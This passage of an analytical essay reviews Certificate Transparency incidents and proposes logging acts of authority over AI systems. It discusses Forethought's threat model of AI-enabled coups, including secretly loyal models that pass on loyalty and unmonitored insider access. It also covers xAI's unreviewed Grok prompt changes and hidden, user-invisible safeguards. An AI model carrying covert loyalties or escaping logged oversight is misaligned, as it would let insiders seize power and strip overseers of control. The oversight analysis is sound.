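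The Commission and the European CAs argued that people should be able to see who is behind a website. Browsers had largely stopped showing this when they removed the green EV display. Qualified CAs already undergo audits and answer to public authorities, and the Commission and the European CAs argued that a private company abroad should not be able to overrule a European supervisor's decision.

Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers objected, most loudly in November 2023, when the draft was close to final. They feared that a government could use a CA it supervised to obtain certificates for intercepting traffic, and that browser makers would not be able to remove that CA. The draft also barred mandatory requirements beyond those in the regulation. The critics took this to mean that browsers could not require CT for QWACs unless European standards required it first. The DigiNotar case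 supports their doubts about official supervision, since the company was registered with the Dutch telecoms regulator and had passed its audits when the intruder got in.

The final text, Regulation 2024/1183, took effect in May 2024 and kept the duty to recognise QWACs and the ban on additional mandatory requirements. A new Article 45a lets a browser maker take precautionary measures when it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the loss of integrity of an identified certificate or set of certificates. The browser maker must promptly notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's holder. If the supervisor investigates and decides not to withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

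The critics won a concession in the preamble, under which the duty does not affect browser makers' freedom to secure connections with the technology they consider most appropriate. The Commission added a statement that browsers may keep their own security policies and need not use QWACs to set up encryption. European standards now allow a website to present an ordinary certificate, subject to all the browser's rules, for the encrypted connection, and a separate QWAC that only identifies the owner. CT continues to protect the connection under this arrangement.

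The preamble and the Commission's statement are weaker protection than an article, because a court cannot use a preamble to override the regulation's operative text. Article 45a also fits some past removals poorly. Nobody could identify all of DigiNotar's false certificates, so a browser maker would have had to argue that everything the company had issued was one "set". In Entrust's case, a browser maker would have had no known breach to cite.

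### Roots that the browser makers did not choose

The CT rules apply only to CAs that browsers trust by default. Companies often run a private CA and install its root on their employees' computers. Google's root policy does not apply to such a CA, and Chrome accepts its certificates without SCTs. This exemption keeps the names of internal servers out of public logs. It also lets an employer's equipment use unlogged certificates for outside websites to decrypt and inspect its staff's web traffic.

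A government can use the same exemption if it can get its root onto people's devices. In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan began telling customers to install a government root, and researchers observed that connections to sites including Google and Facebook were being intercepted. CT could not expose the certificates, because browsers did not require them to be logged. In August, Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked that specific root in their browsers, even for users who had installed it.

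## What has public logging caught, and what has it missed?

Between 22 and 27 September 2026, attackers obtained valid certificates for Google and YouTube addresses in Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. The CAs had apparently followed the rules. The certificates appeared in public logs, but the CAs took between 34 hours and six and a half days to revoke them.

### Three hijacked country domains

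Every country-code top-level domain (ccTLD), such as .gh for Ghana, has a registry, an organisation that keeps the master record of which DNS servers answer for each name. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), attackers compromised the registries for .gh, .sl and .as and changed DNS records.

The attackers could send any DNS query about google.com.gh to their own server. When they applied for a certificate, they passed the CA's usual test for control of the domain because they controlled the server that answered it. Repeating the test from several points on the internet could not help, since the false records looked the same from everywhere.

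The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) lists 12 certificates for seven Google and YouTube domains. The site found the certificates through two public log-search services. Seven of the 12 were wildcards, which also cover subdomains. Domain Brief, a German newsletter, did its own search, and its article *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* gives the same dates.

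| Certificates | First logged | Revoked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for .gh, from Let's Encrypt | 22 September | 26 September | About 3 days 15 hours |
| 1 for .sl, from ZeroSSL | 25 September | 26 September | 34 hours |
| 5 for .sl, from Let's Encrypt | 25 September | 1 October | About 6 days 14 hours |
| 4 for .as, from Let's Encrypt | 27 September | 1 October | About 4 days 15 hours |

These gaps include both the time to notice a certificate and the time to act on it. Chrome users may have been protected sooner, because Google also blocked the certificates through the revocation list it sends to browsers. Google wrote on Tuesday 6 October that it had learned of the hijacks "last week". If that is literally true, Google learned of them at least five days after the first certificate reached the logs, and someone else probably prompted the three revocations on 26 September.

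Few companies were better equipped to notice than Google, whose engineers designed CT. The Hacker News found that all the other certificates logged for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as since at least 10 September had come from Google's own CA. A monitor that flagged certificates from any other issuer could have alerted Google on 22 September, three days before the attackers moved on to Sierra Leone.

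The logs were more useful after the attack had been discovered. Anyone who knew the three affected ccTLDs and the dates of the attack could search for other suspicious certificates issued around the same time. Google found more victims this way, including leading global brands, and blocked those certificates too. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google contacted the domain owners where it could, but warned that its analysis might have missed some domains.

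The highest published count is 32 certificates. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* attributes the count to the news site iTnews, which compared log records with Chrome's blocklist. It notes that nobody had independently reproduced the count. If the count is right and includes the 12 above, about 20 certificates were for other organisations' domains. Most of the certificates in each hijack were issued within a span of about 90 minutes, so even a prompt alert would probably have come too late to stop many of them.

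Google advises domain owners to publish restrictive CAA records, the DNS entries that name the permitted CAs, and to tie them to a particular customer account at the CA. A hijacker who controls the DNS can remove such a record, but the owner can restore it after regaining control. The restored record stops the hijacker from obtaining more certificates using an earlier successful domain check, which a CA may rely on for some time. Account bindings can also help when an attacker controls the traffic to a website but not its DNS. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, by the designer of account bindings, discusses them after such an attack on a chat service.

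On 4 November 2017, *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt* (Cater, 2017) reported that Mozilla had blocked many certificates under Togo's .tg domain, including some for google.tg. Let's Encrypt had issued them three days earlier, and Mozilla's note cited "registry problems" as the reason for blocking them.

### A private key equal to four

Three weeks after the hijacks, the Indian CA eMudhra had a failure, and investigators needed to know whether anyone had forged certificates. This time, they used the logs to look for evidence that nobody had.

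On 17 October 2026, a researcher called Wayne sent the root programs the message "We have a problem here - Wayne", signed with the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates. Wayne got the keys without breaking into anything, because eMudhra had generated them so badly that anyone could work them out from the public certificates, according to the disclosure site *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

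The keys were of a common type based on an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own rule for addition. The private key is a number, d. The public key is the point that results from adding a fixed, publicly known point G to itself until there are d copies:

```
public key = d × G
```

Computing d × G is quick even when d is enormous, because software can use repeated doubling. No one knows a practical way to work out d from the public key, provided d was chosen at random from the full range, which has roughly 10^115 values on the curve eMudhra used.

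Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight keys on a laptop. Each consisted of 47 bytes of zeros followed by a single byte, so d could not be higher than 255. For one intermediate the whole search looked like this:

```
1 × G   no match
2 × G   no match
3 × G   no match
4 × G   matches the public key in the certificate
```

The private key was 4. The other seven were 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

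Routine checks would not have found the problem, because 4 × G is a valid point on the curve and the certificates were correctly formatted. eMudhra created these intermediates in April 2025, and CAs have to list their intermediates in a public database, yet the flaw went unreported for about 18 months.

Software that did not trust eMudhra was also at risk, because Sectigo, a much larger CA, had also signed all eight intermediates in May 2025, which gave forged certificates a second route to a trusted root. Chrome and Firefox blocked the intermediates on 17 October, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Mozilla also removed the eMudhra root. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public incident record, links to complaints from people who could no longer load two Indian government websites.

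### What an empty log can prove

For 18 months, anyone who tried the first 255 numbers could have made a certificate for any website. But an up-to-date copy of Chrome would have accepted the certificate only with signed certificate timestamps from at least two logs, so any forgery it accepted should appear in the logs under one of the eight intermediates.

The logs contained no entries for these intermediates from the period. The disclosure site concludes that Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari could not have been attacked, because they all enforce CT. After DigiNotar, a gap in the records proved nothing because the intruder could change them. In this case, someone who had only worked out eMudhra's keys could not have deleted entries from the logs, which other organisations run.

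The inference was unusually straightforward because eMudhra had apparently never used these intermediates for public websites. If the intermediates had issued thousands of genuine certificates, investigators would have had to check each one against eMudhra's records or ask the domain's owner.

It also depends on some assumptions, mainly that the logs worked as promised. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* finds in a formal analysis that CT without further checks can identify a culprit only if the log is honest. In the paper's model, auditing SCTs removes the need to trust the log, but in practice Chrome audits only a small sample of connections.

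A forger could have kept a certificate out of the logs only if at least two log operators had each broken a promise to publish it or lost their keys to the forger. There is no sign that this happened, and it would have been far harder than guessing a number below 256, but it was possible, so the result is strong evidence rather than proof.

The conclusion also holds only if the search covered every log the browsers accepted during those 18 months, including any that have since closed, and the search tool returned every match. It applies only to software that was enforcing CT at the time, and Firefox on desktop computers had started doing so just two months before eMudhra created the keys. Two of the eight intermediates were for signing software, not websites, and CT does not cover software signatures.

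Programs other than browsers had no comparable assurance. According to Helme, curl, Python, Node, Go, Java and git, among others, trust a list of CAs stored on the computer by default and check neither revocation nor CT. When eMudhra and Sectigo revoked the intermediates, these programs kept trusting them until someone updated the list or the program. A forger could have done serious damage in the meantime, because many tools install software by downloading a script over an encrypted connection and running it without a further signature check. Nobody knows whether this happened. An attacker targeting such a program had no need to log the certificate, so the empty logs are not evidence that no attack took place.

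### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

In September 2025, people reading the logs noticed that the Croatian CA Fina had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, which looks up domain names for millions of devices. Someone with one of these false certificates and control of the network could have read those lookups and altered the answers.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) counts 12 such certificates, the first from February 2024, so they had been appearing in public for more than 18 months. Some should have looked odd to anyone who opened them, because they named a fictional company, TEST D.D., and unregistered domains.

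Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for internal tests, had made a mistake entering the IP addresses, and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify that the keys had been destroyed. It found no evidence of an attack, but acknowledged that it probably could not see one carried out between a user and its servers. Fina had revoked nine of the certificates before the public reports, five of them within an hour of issue. The other three were still usable, one of them more than three months after issue.

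Cloudflare runs a CT log and sells a service that warns customers about new certificates for their domains, but it wrote of its own monitoring, "We failed three times". Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were not good enough to separate suspicious certificates from the huge number of legitimate ones Cloudflare orders. Staff had also not switched on alerts for all the company's domains, because the alerts were so noisy.

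Even the public reports took time to get Cloudflare's attention. Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Others sent warnings through Cloudflare's security-report system on 2 and 3 September, and Cloudflare staff misjudged both. On the morning of 3 September, the team noticed a message to a CT mailing list. It then acted quickly, and Fina revoked the last certificate within 20 hours.

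Cloudflare called the detection lucky. Apple, Google and Mozilla did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, and most DNS software accepts certificates without SCTs. So even if Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, they would still have worked against some of the people at risk.

### How much do monitors miss?

By 2022 the logs were growing by about 15 million entries a day, too many for most domain owners to read themselves. Owners rely instead on monitors, which are companies that collect the entries and offer a search page or email alerts. If a monitor misses a certificate, the owner is no better off than if the CA had never logged it.

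*Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test of Certificate Transparency monitors. In this study and a follow-up, the researchers looked up 6,000 randomly chosen domains on several popular monitors. No monitor returned a complete set of certificates for every domain, and each missed between 12.6 and 52.3 per cent of the relevant certificates.

The problem for a typical owner may have been smaller than those percentages suggest. The researchers counted certificates for every subdomain and wildcards for the parent domain as relevant, so a monitor could miss many and still find those for the main address. On the other hand, nobody has a complete list to compare with. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines the results of several monitors into a reference set, which omits any certificate that all of them missed.

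Sun and colleagues built a program, called a watcher, that sends the same queries to different monitors and checks whether their results differ. When certificates are missing, it looks for features they share, to help locate the bug. The researchers ran it on 4,000 random domains for 52 days in early 2020, then ran further experiments. In all, they examined 8.26 million certificates from six monitors and found 14 likely flaws in design or programming.

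A flaw in Entrust's search service could have let an attacker hide a certificate that was in a public log. Domain names are not case-sensitive, but the service's searches were. A certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would work for Facebook's real address, yet a search for "www.facebook.com" would not find it. An attacker who knew which monitor a company used could have chosen a spelling that the monitor would miss.

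The researchers reported the flaws to the monitors' operators. The figures are now at least six years old, and Google's service, one of those studied, has since closed. SSLMate now follows every log that Apple or Chrome accepts for new certificates or keeps open for reading, which should remove one source of gaps. But a monitor that collects every certificate can still return incomplete search results, as the Entrust flaw shows. An owner can reduce the risk by using two monitors with different software.

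Monitors can find problems very quickly when they don't need the owner's judgement. In 2023, Let's Encrypt issued 645 certificates that did not properly match their precertificates, and Ayer of SSLMate discovered the problem within minutes, according to Feisty Duck's *Four CA Stories*. A program can detect that kind of error in anyone's certificate, but to detect that Cloudflare hadn't ordered Fina's certificates, it would have needed a list from Cloudflare of the certificates it had ordered.

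### Who reads the alerts?

Cloudflare provides the nearest thing to a count of monitoring users. In August 2026, its alerts were on for more than 650,000 customer domains, according to Yang and Nakarikanti in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*. Other companies have monitoring customers too, but that is a tiny share of the hundreds of millions of registered domains.

Cloudflare obtains and renews certificates on its customers' behalf, in some cases six times a year, and used to email them an alert about each one. Many of those customers probably ignored the emails. One who switched the alerts off wrote, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end." Shorter certificate lifetimes would have made this worse by triggering more alerts.

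Cloudflare responded by filtering out its own certificates. It now records a hash of the public key whenever it creates a key pair for a customer. When a certificate appears in a log, the alert system hashes the certificate's public key and checks for a match. A match means Cloudflare ordered the certificate, so the system sends no email. An attacker can't easily abuse the filter, because a certificate with Cloudflare's public key is useless without the corresponding private key.

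The filter works because Cloudflare knows which certificates it ordered. Many large organisations don't have a full record of theirs. SecurityBrief reports that in a 2026 survey of more than 400 senior technology staff at organisations with over 1,000 employees, only 34 per cent said they had a complete, up-to-date view of their own certificates. DigiCert, which commissioned the survey, sells certificate management, so it has an interest in a low figure. Still, an organisation without a full record will struggle to tell a false certificate from one that another department bought.

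### Genuine certificates in the wrong hands

An attacker who steals a website's private key can impersonate the site using its real certificate. The site's owner ordered that certificate, so its log entry will look normal. CT was not designed to detect this kind of theft.

The logs can help measure private key leaks. *Private Key Leaks* (Ferry and Valadon, 2026) started with 945,560 private keys that people had exposed by accident, for example in code published on GitHub. A leaked key doesn't come with the name of the website that uses it, so the researchers matched the keys against Google's historical collection of logged certificates. They linked 42,690 of the keys to 139,767 certificates.

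Most of these certificates were no longer usable, but 2,622 were still valid, so anyone who found a certificate's key could have impersonated its website. CAs had revoked only 80 certificates, and had correctly recorded a compromised key as the reason for just three. A certificate revoked without the right reason may never reach Chrome's revocation list. The logs made it possible to find thousands of dangerous certificates, but few owners or CAs had dealt with them.

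### Attackers read the logs too

Logging a new certificate often reveals a new server, sometimes before its owner has finished securing it. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) tested whether anyone exploits this. The researchers created 11 subdomains with random 12-character names that were impractical to guess, and revealed them only by obtaining certificates, which put the names in the logs. They gave each subdomain its own IPv6 address, because the IPv6 range is so large that a random scan would almost never hit it. Any visitor had therefore almost certainly found the name in a log.

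The first visitors arrived within minutes. The experiment's eleven names are enough to show that strangers watch the logs and act on what they find. We can't tell from them how many of those strangers mean harm, because security companies and researchers also scan new servers. The experiment is also eight years old, and the tools for reading logs have improved since.

Attackers can use the logs more easily than domain owners can. An attacker can try every new name automatically, and it doesn't matter if most are useless, while an owner has to decide whether each certificate is legitimate. Attackers can also use the logs to find CAs that make mistakes. Anyone looking for a careless CA that Microsoft trusted could have found Fina's test certificates long before Cloudflare did.

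### What nobody can count

The logs record that a CA issued a certificate, but not whether anyone used it. Investigators estimated the number of DigiNotar's victims from OCSP queries. Let's Encrypt issued 11 of the 12 certificates for Google and YouTube in the 2026 hijacks, but it had closed its OCSP service a year earlier. No similar record exists for those 11, so outsiders can't tell how many people's traffic the attackers intercepted, if any.

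The number of false certificates that escaped notice is also unknown. Fina's case came to light only because Fina logged certificates when it didn't have to. A rise in reports of misissuance could mean that CAs are making more mistakes or that more people are looking for them.

Deterrence is even harder to measure, because an attacker who gives up leaves no log entry. Comparing attacks on Chrome and Firefox users from 2018 to 2025, when Chrome enforced CT and Firefox did not, would not reliably show it. Attackers deterred by CT should have preferred to target Firefox users, but they could have used unlogged certificates, which researchers are least likely to find. CAs also improved their domain checks and shortened certificate lifetimes over the same period, so a fall in attacks would not have a single obvious cause.

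Public logging did not deter the 2026 hijackers. They must have expected their certificates to become public, but perhaps a few days were enough for their purposes. The false Google certificate from DigiNotar remained usable for seven weeks, whereas each of the 12 certificates in 2026 was usable for less than seven days. The logs may explain part of that difference, but Google hasn't said what first alerted it to the hijacks.

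## Which acts of authority over an AI system could be logged?

Certificate Transparency (CT) records one kind of decision, a certificate authority's decision to sign a certificate, whereas the people in charge of an AI system make many kinds. An act of authority is a decision that changes what the system will do, for whom, or under whose control. Users often hear nothing about these decisions.

Most people use AI models as a service. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer's staff can change it for every user at once without anyone installing anything. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of ChatGPT, which began flattering its users in April 2025 after OpenAI silently updated it.

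Outsiders also have some control over a model. A business that builds a product on a model writes its own system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Governments can also intervene. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release.

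### What people can change

| What changes | Who can usually change it | What a log entry could record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model | Research and engineering staff | A hash of the weights |
| System prompt | The developer's product staff, or a business customer for its own product | A hash of the text |
| Published behaviour rules, which describe how the model should act | Policy staff and executives | The text and its date |
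| Filters, separate programs that block or divert some requests | Safety staff | A hash of the program and its settings |
| Exemptions, which lift restrictions for particular customers | Safety and sales staff, executives | The customer, the restrictions lifted and an end date |
| Privileged access, such as use of a model without safeguards | Executives and system administrators | Who has access, to what, and until when |
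| Large internal uses, such as training the next model | Research leaders and executives | The purpose, the computing power and the approvers |

Weights, prompts, rules and filters are files, so a developer can log a hash of each one, and anyone who later gets a copy can check it against the log. An exemption is a permission, so its log entry is only the developer's own description, which outsiders can't check against a file. Anthropic, for example, released the model behind Fable 5 in a second version, Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted for approved cybersecurity professionals and infrastructure providers. A log could list those customers, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the list was complete. Privileged access and internal uses have the same problem.

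A hash of the weights shows that a model has changed, but not how. The model's behaviour can also change while the weights stay the same. In 2024 Anthropic amplified the parts of Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began recommending a drive across the bridge to people who asked how to spend $10. According to a passage from Anthropic's launch document for Fable 5, quoted in the essay *“Trust Us” Is Not a Control Surface*, Anthropic planned to make the model less effective on requests that look like work on advanced AI. It would do this by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal state, and it wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A log that covered only the weights and the standard prompt would not record these changes.

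### Why these decisions matter for abuse of power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how control over AI systems could lead to control over a country. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems that obeyed one person replaced them, that check would disappear.

Several of the decisions in the table could contribute. Behaviour rules could require military or government systems to obey even illegal orders from a leader. An executive could have the company's AI systems train the next model to be secretly loyal to that executive, and each model could pass the loyalty on until one ran military equipment. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the most capable model, perhaps arguing that monitoring slows the work or creates legal risk. Forethought considers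 senior insiders the most serious threat because they may already have the permissions they need, or be able to demand them.

The argument rests on scenarios, and it assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. But its proposals for record-keeping don't depend on the most extreme scenarios. Forethought recommends that AI developers:

- log their internal use of AI and review it for attempts to get around security or insert secret loyalties;
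- compare that use with each person's role and duties, since a request to train a model without safeguards may be legitimate for one employee and not for another;
- allow access to models without safeguards only through software that logs and monitors it, or only with several people's permission;
- hash a model's weights immediately after training, save the hash in several safe places, and check regularly that it still matches.

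If a developer keeps a powerful capability from trusted outsiders, those outsiders should at least be able to monitor its use: "Logs and transcripts should be saved and shared with multiple trusted actors." For military uses and AI research, Forethought wants trusted outsiders to know who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power. The public would get a redacted version.

The trusted parties would include a significant number of the developer's own employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to check that the information was accurate and the redactions were justified. Where possible, academics, journalists, civil society groups and allied countries would also receive information.

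Forethought also wants users to always be able to see the behaviour rules of the models they use. In sensitive settings, several parties would get the full rules and the public would get a redacted copy. Developers would publish evidence of how well their models follow the rules.

These proposals differ from CT in two ways. Much of what Forethought wants to log is everyday use, which produces far more data than a list of changes and is far more private. Forethought also relies on auditors to verify the records, whereas CT lets anyone check that entries have only been added to a log. With a Merkle tree log, legislators from rival parties could compare roots to confirm that they had received the same records and that nobody had altered old ones. They would still need the auditors to check whether the records were true and complete.

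### The Grok incident of May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people mention it in posts on Musk's social network X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it answered unrelated questions with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. One person asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that Grok told users it had been "instructed by my creators" to accept the genocide as real. The replies stopped later that day, and someone deleted many of them.

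xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on Thursday it posted a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces in full. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had circumvented xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing software, where the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

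The statement did not name the person, quote the altered text or explain how the change got past review. Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci text presented as the new instruction, but Platformer warns against trusting it because chatbots make things up. xAI later blamed the same change for Grok's responses questioning how many Jews had died in the Holocaust, and outsiders couldn't check that explanation either.

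It was the second such incident in three months. In February, users had discovered an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that the employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". So xAI already knew that one person could change Grok's instructions alone. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump remained softer after xAI removed the instruction.

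### What the published prompts revealed

Outsiders soon used the GitHub files. On 7 July 2025, xAI changed the prompt again. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, compared the new text with the old for Fortune (2025), as a monitor would in CT. xAI now instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Hansen connected these lines to a rightward shift in Grok's answers.

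On 8 July, Grok began posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, guessed from the published prompt that the same new lines were responsible. But xAI then blamed other instructions, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the published history, so his guess, though reasonable, had relied on an incomplete record. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each prompt automatically when it went into use.

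xAI's explanation was that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had been active for 16 hours. It had brought back old instructions and made Grok prone to echo extremist posts by X users. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, because a small change in wording would not push other companies' models that far. If he is right, part of the cause lay in how xAI had trained the model, which a prompt log doesn't show.

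Grok 4, released the same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects, although its official prompt did not tell it to, according to The Decoder. xAI responded by adding a line that told Grok to form its own view. Readers of the GitHub files could see this correction but not what had caused the behavior.

### Why a published template is not enough

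Even a complete and current prompt file may not show what the model reads. xAI's GitHub page labels its prompts as Jinja, a format for templates with gaps that software fills in later. Here is an invented example, in simplified notation:

```
You are a helpful assistant on X.
Today's date is {date}.
If there are extra rules, follow them: {extra_rules}
```

Whoever sets `extra_rules` can give the model a new instruction, such as an order to mention South Africa in every reply, without changing the public file. The July incident was similar because the instructions xAI blamed came from code outside the published files.

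Business customers face a related problem. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison describes how, in August 2025, he asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API. The model answered correctly, although he hadn't supplied the date, and did so again when he added his own system prompt. OpenAI was evidently inserting text that he couldn't see. A customer that logged its own prompt would therefore have logged only part of the model's instructions.

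### What developers publish in 2026

xAI's repository appears to have gone out of date. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary of GitHub data, showed that the last change was six months old and rated the project inactive. Perhaps the prompts hadn't changed, or perhaps xAI had stopped publishing them, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the repository. A third-party collection, *System Prompts Leaks*, meanwhile offered prompts for Grok 4.2, which it called xAI's latest model.

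Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes to them. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, the published prompts don't apply to customers who connect their own software to Claude, and they omit descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

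Willison had an AI tool split Anthropic's page into separate files with "fake git commit dates" so that he could compare versions. This was harmless, but it shows that the author of a GitHub change can enter any date, just as a CA can choose the start date it writes in a certificate. Someone could detect a rewritten history by comparing it with a copy made before the rewrite.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers disclosed no system prompts for their most advanced systems. OpenAI does include prompts in the open-source code of its programming tool, Codex. For most other products, outsiders rely on text that people have extracted from the model, and they have no official copy to check it against.

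More developers publish behaviour rules, but they are still a minority. OpenAI released six dated versions of its Model Spec between May 2024 and December 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no detailed equivalent from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese developers it assessed. Meta had promised to publish one. New rules have no effect until the developer trains or instructs a model to follow them, so a log would need to record which models use each version.

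Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include their behaviour rules and the system prompt in a report on each model. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may see a prompt that the public does not.

### A log entry for a prompt change

A more useful record would cover the whole text that the developer sends to the model, and the developer would have to create it before the change took effect. For the Grok bot, an entry might look like this, with invented details and shortened hashes:

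```
type:           system prompt change
system:         Grok reply bot on X
in force from:  2025-05-14 10:15 UTC
old text:       SHA-256 7c1e...
new text:       SHA-256 e09b...
data inserted:  date, user's post, earlier posts in thread
approved by:    reviewer A (signature), reviewer B (signature)
reason:         "Correct the format of dates in replies"
signed by:      xAI's release key
```

To calculate the hash, the developer assembles the prompt from the template, fills in every instruction, and leaves marked gaps only for data such as the date or the user's post. A template with three optional paragraphs has 2^3 = 8 possible texts. The developer can hash all eight, arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree and log its root. Ten optional paragraphs give 1,024 texts, which is still manageable. A gap like `extra_rules` could hold anything, so the developer would have to log each new value as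 a new prompt.

The log entry can't include the user's post, because each post is different and may be private. This is a weakness, because a model may follow instructions hidden in a post, and the log would omit them. But a stranger who tricks the model this way has no authority over it, and the log is meant to record the decisions of people who do.

The time should be in UTC. xAI gave the time of its incident as 3:15 a.m. "PST", but California was on daylight time in May, so the change could have happened at either 10:15 or 11:15 UTC.

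The two reviewers sign the entry with their own keys. Unlike DigiNotar's signing device, a log could check for both approvals and refuse an entry that lacked either one. It couldn't check whether the stated reason was true, but a signed entry that gave a false reason would be useful evidence in a later investigation.

An entry can contain the hash alone or both the hash and the full text. The full text is much more informative, but some prompts contain secrets, so a workable log would need a way to handle confidential entries.

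### Replaying the Grok incident

If xAI had been using such a log in May 2025, and its servers had refused to load any prompt without a matching entry, the employee would have needed two reviewers' signatures. Getting them would have required persuading colleagues or stealing their keys. Making software refuse unlogged prompts is a separate problem.

If the employee had got the signatures, an entry would have appeared in the log before the first strange reply. If the entry included the full text, anyone could have read the instruction more than a day and a half before xAI's statement and quoted it to the company. With only a hash, outsiders would have seen that someone had changed the X bot's prompt at 3:15 a.m., which is unusual but not alarming in itself.

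A hash would have become more useful once people started asking Grok about its instructions. If Grok had recited its prompt exactly, Tufekci could have confirmed that the text was genuine by hashing it and comparing the result with the log. A mismatch would have meant little, since Grok could easily have got a comma wrong.

When xAI reversed the change, it would have logged another entry. If the new hash in that entry matched the hash of the prompt in use before the incident, outsiders would have known that xAI had restored the old prompt exactly. In February, a match would have suggested that Grok's softer answers about Musk and Trump had a cause outside the prompt, and a mismatch would have shown that xAI had not fully restored the old text. The times of the two May entries would have shown whether the altered prompt was still in use when Grok questioned the Holocaust figures.

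Outsiders would not have learned from the log who was responsible, because a signature identifies a key, and someone other than its holder may have used it. They also wouldn't have learned whether a superior had ordered the change, what the motive was, or how many people had read the replies.

All this assumes that the servers enforced the rule. The employee got around xAI's review process and could have got around a voluntary log in the same way. The log would then have shown no change on 14 May, and xAI could have cited it as evidence that there was none. Outsiders could have challenged the log only by obtaining the real prompt and proving that Grok had used it.

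### Who can tell that an entry is false?

In CT, a domain owner can say for certain whether a certificate is false, but no outsider can say for certain whether a change to an AI system was authorised. Hansen could see that Grok's prompt had changed and argue that the change was bad, but he couldn't tell whether xAI's management had approved it. When xAI called the May change unauthorised, nobody outside the company could verify that.

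A few people could recognise some false entries. Reviewers would know if the log listed an approval they never gave, and could set up alerts for entries that use their names. A customer would know if the log listed an exemption it had never requested. Employees in charge of releases could compare the log with their own plans. But these people could detect only forged approvals and invented requests. If a chief executive ordered an abusive change and the proper reviewers signed it, the entry would be accurate. Outsiders would have to judge the change itself, and they could disagree about it.

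| Role in CT | Closest counterpart for AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CA | The developer | Partly. A CA vouches for someone else's key, while a developer describes its own system |
| Certificate | A signed entry for one act of authority | Well for prompts and weights, poorly for exemptions, access and internal uses |
| Log | An append-only log that the developer does not control | Well. The same software could hold either kind of entry |
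| Monitor | Researchers and journalists who compare versions | Well, if they can read the text |
| Browser | The app or program that connects to the model | **No clear counterpart.** The developer often makes the app too, and neither users nor customers can see which prompt is running |
| Domain owner | Reviewers and customers, for entries that name them | **No clear counterpart.** For most entries, no outsider knows whether the change was authorised |
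| Root program | Possibly governments, cloud companies or large customers | **No clear counterpart.** The US government ordered the suspension of a model in 2026, but not for breaking a logging rule |

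## Can software refuse an AI system that is not in the log?

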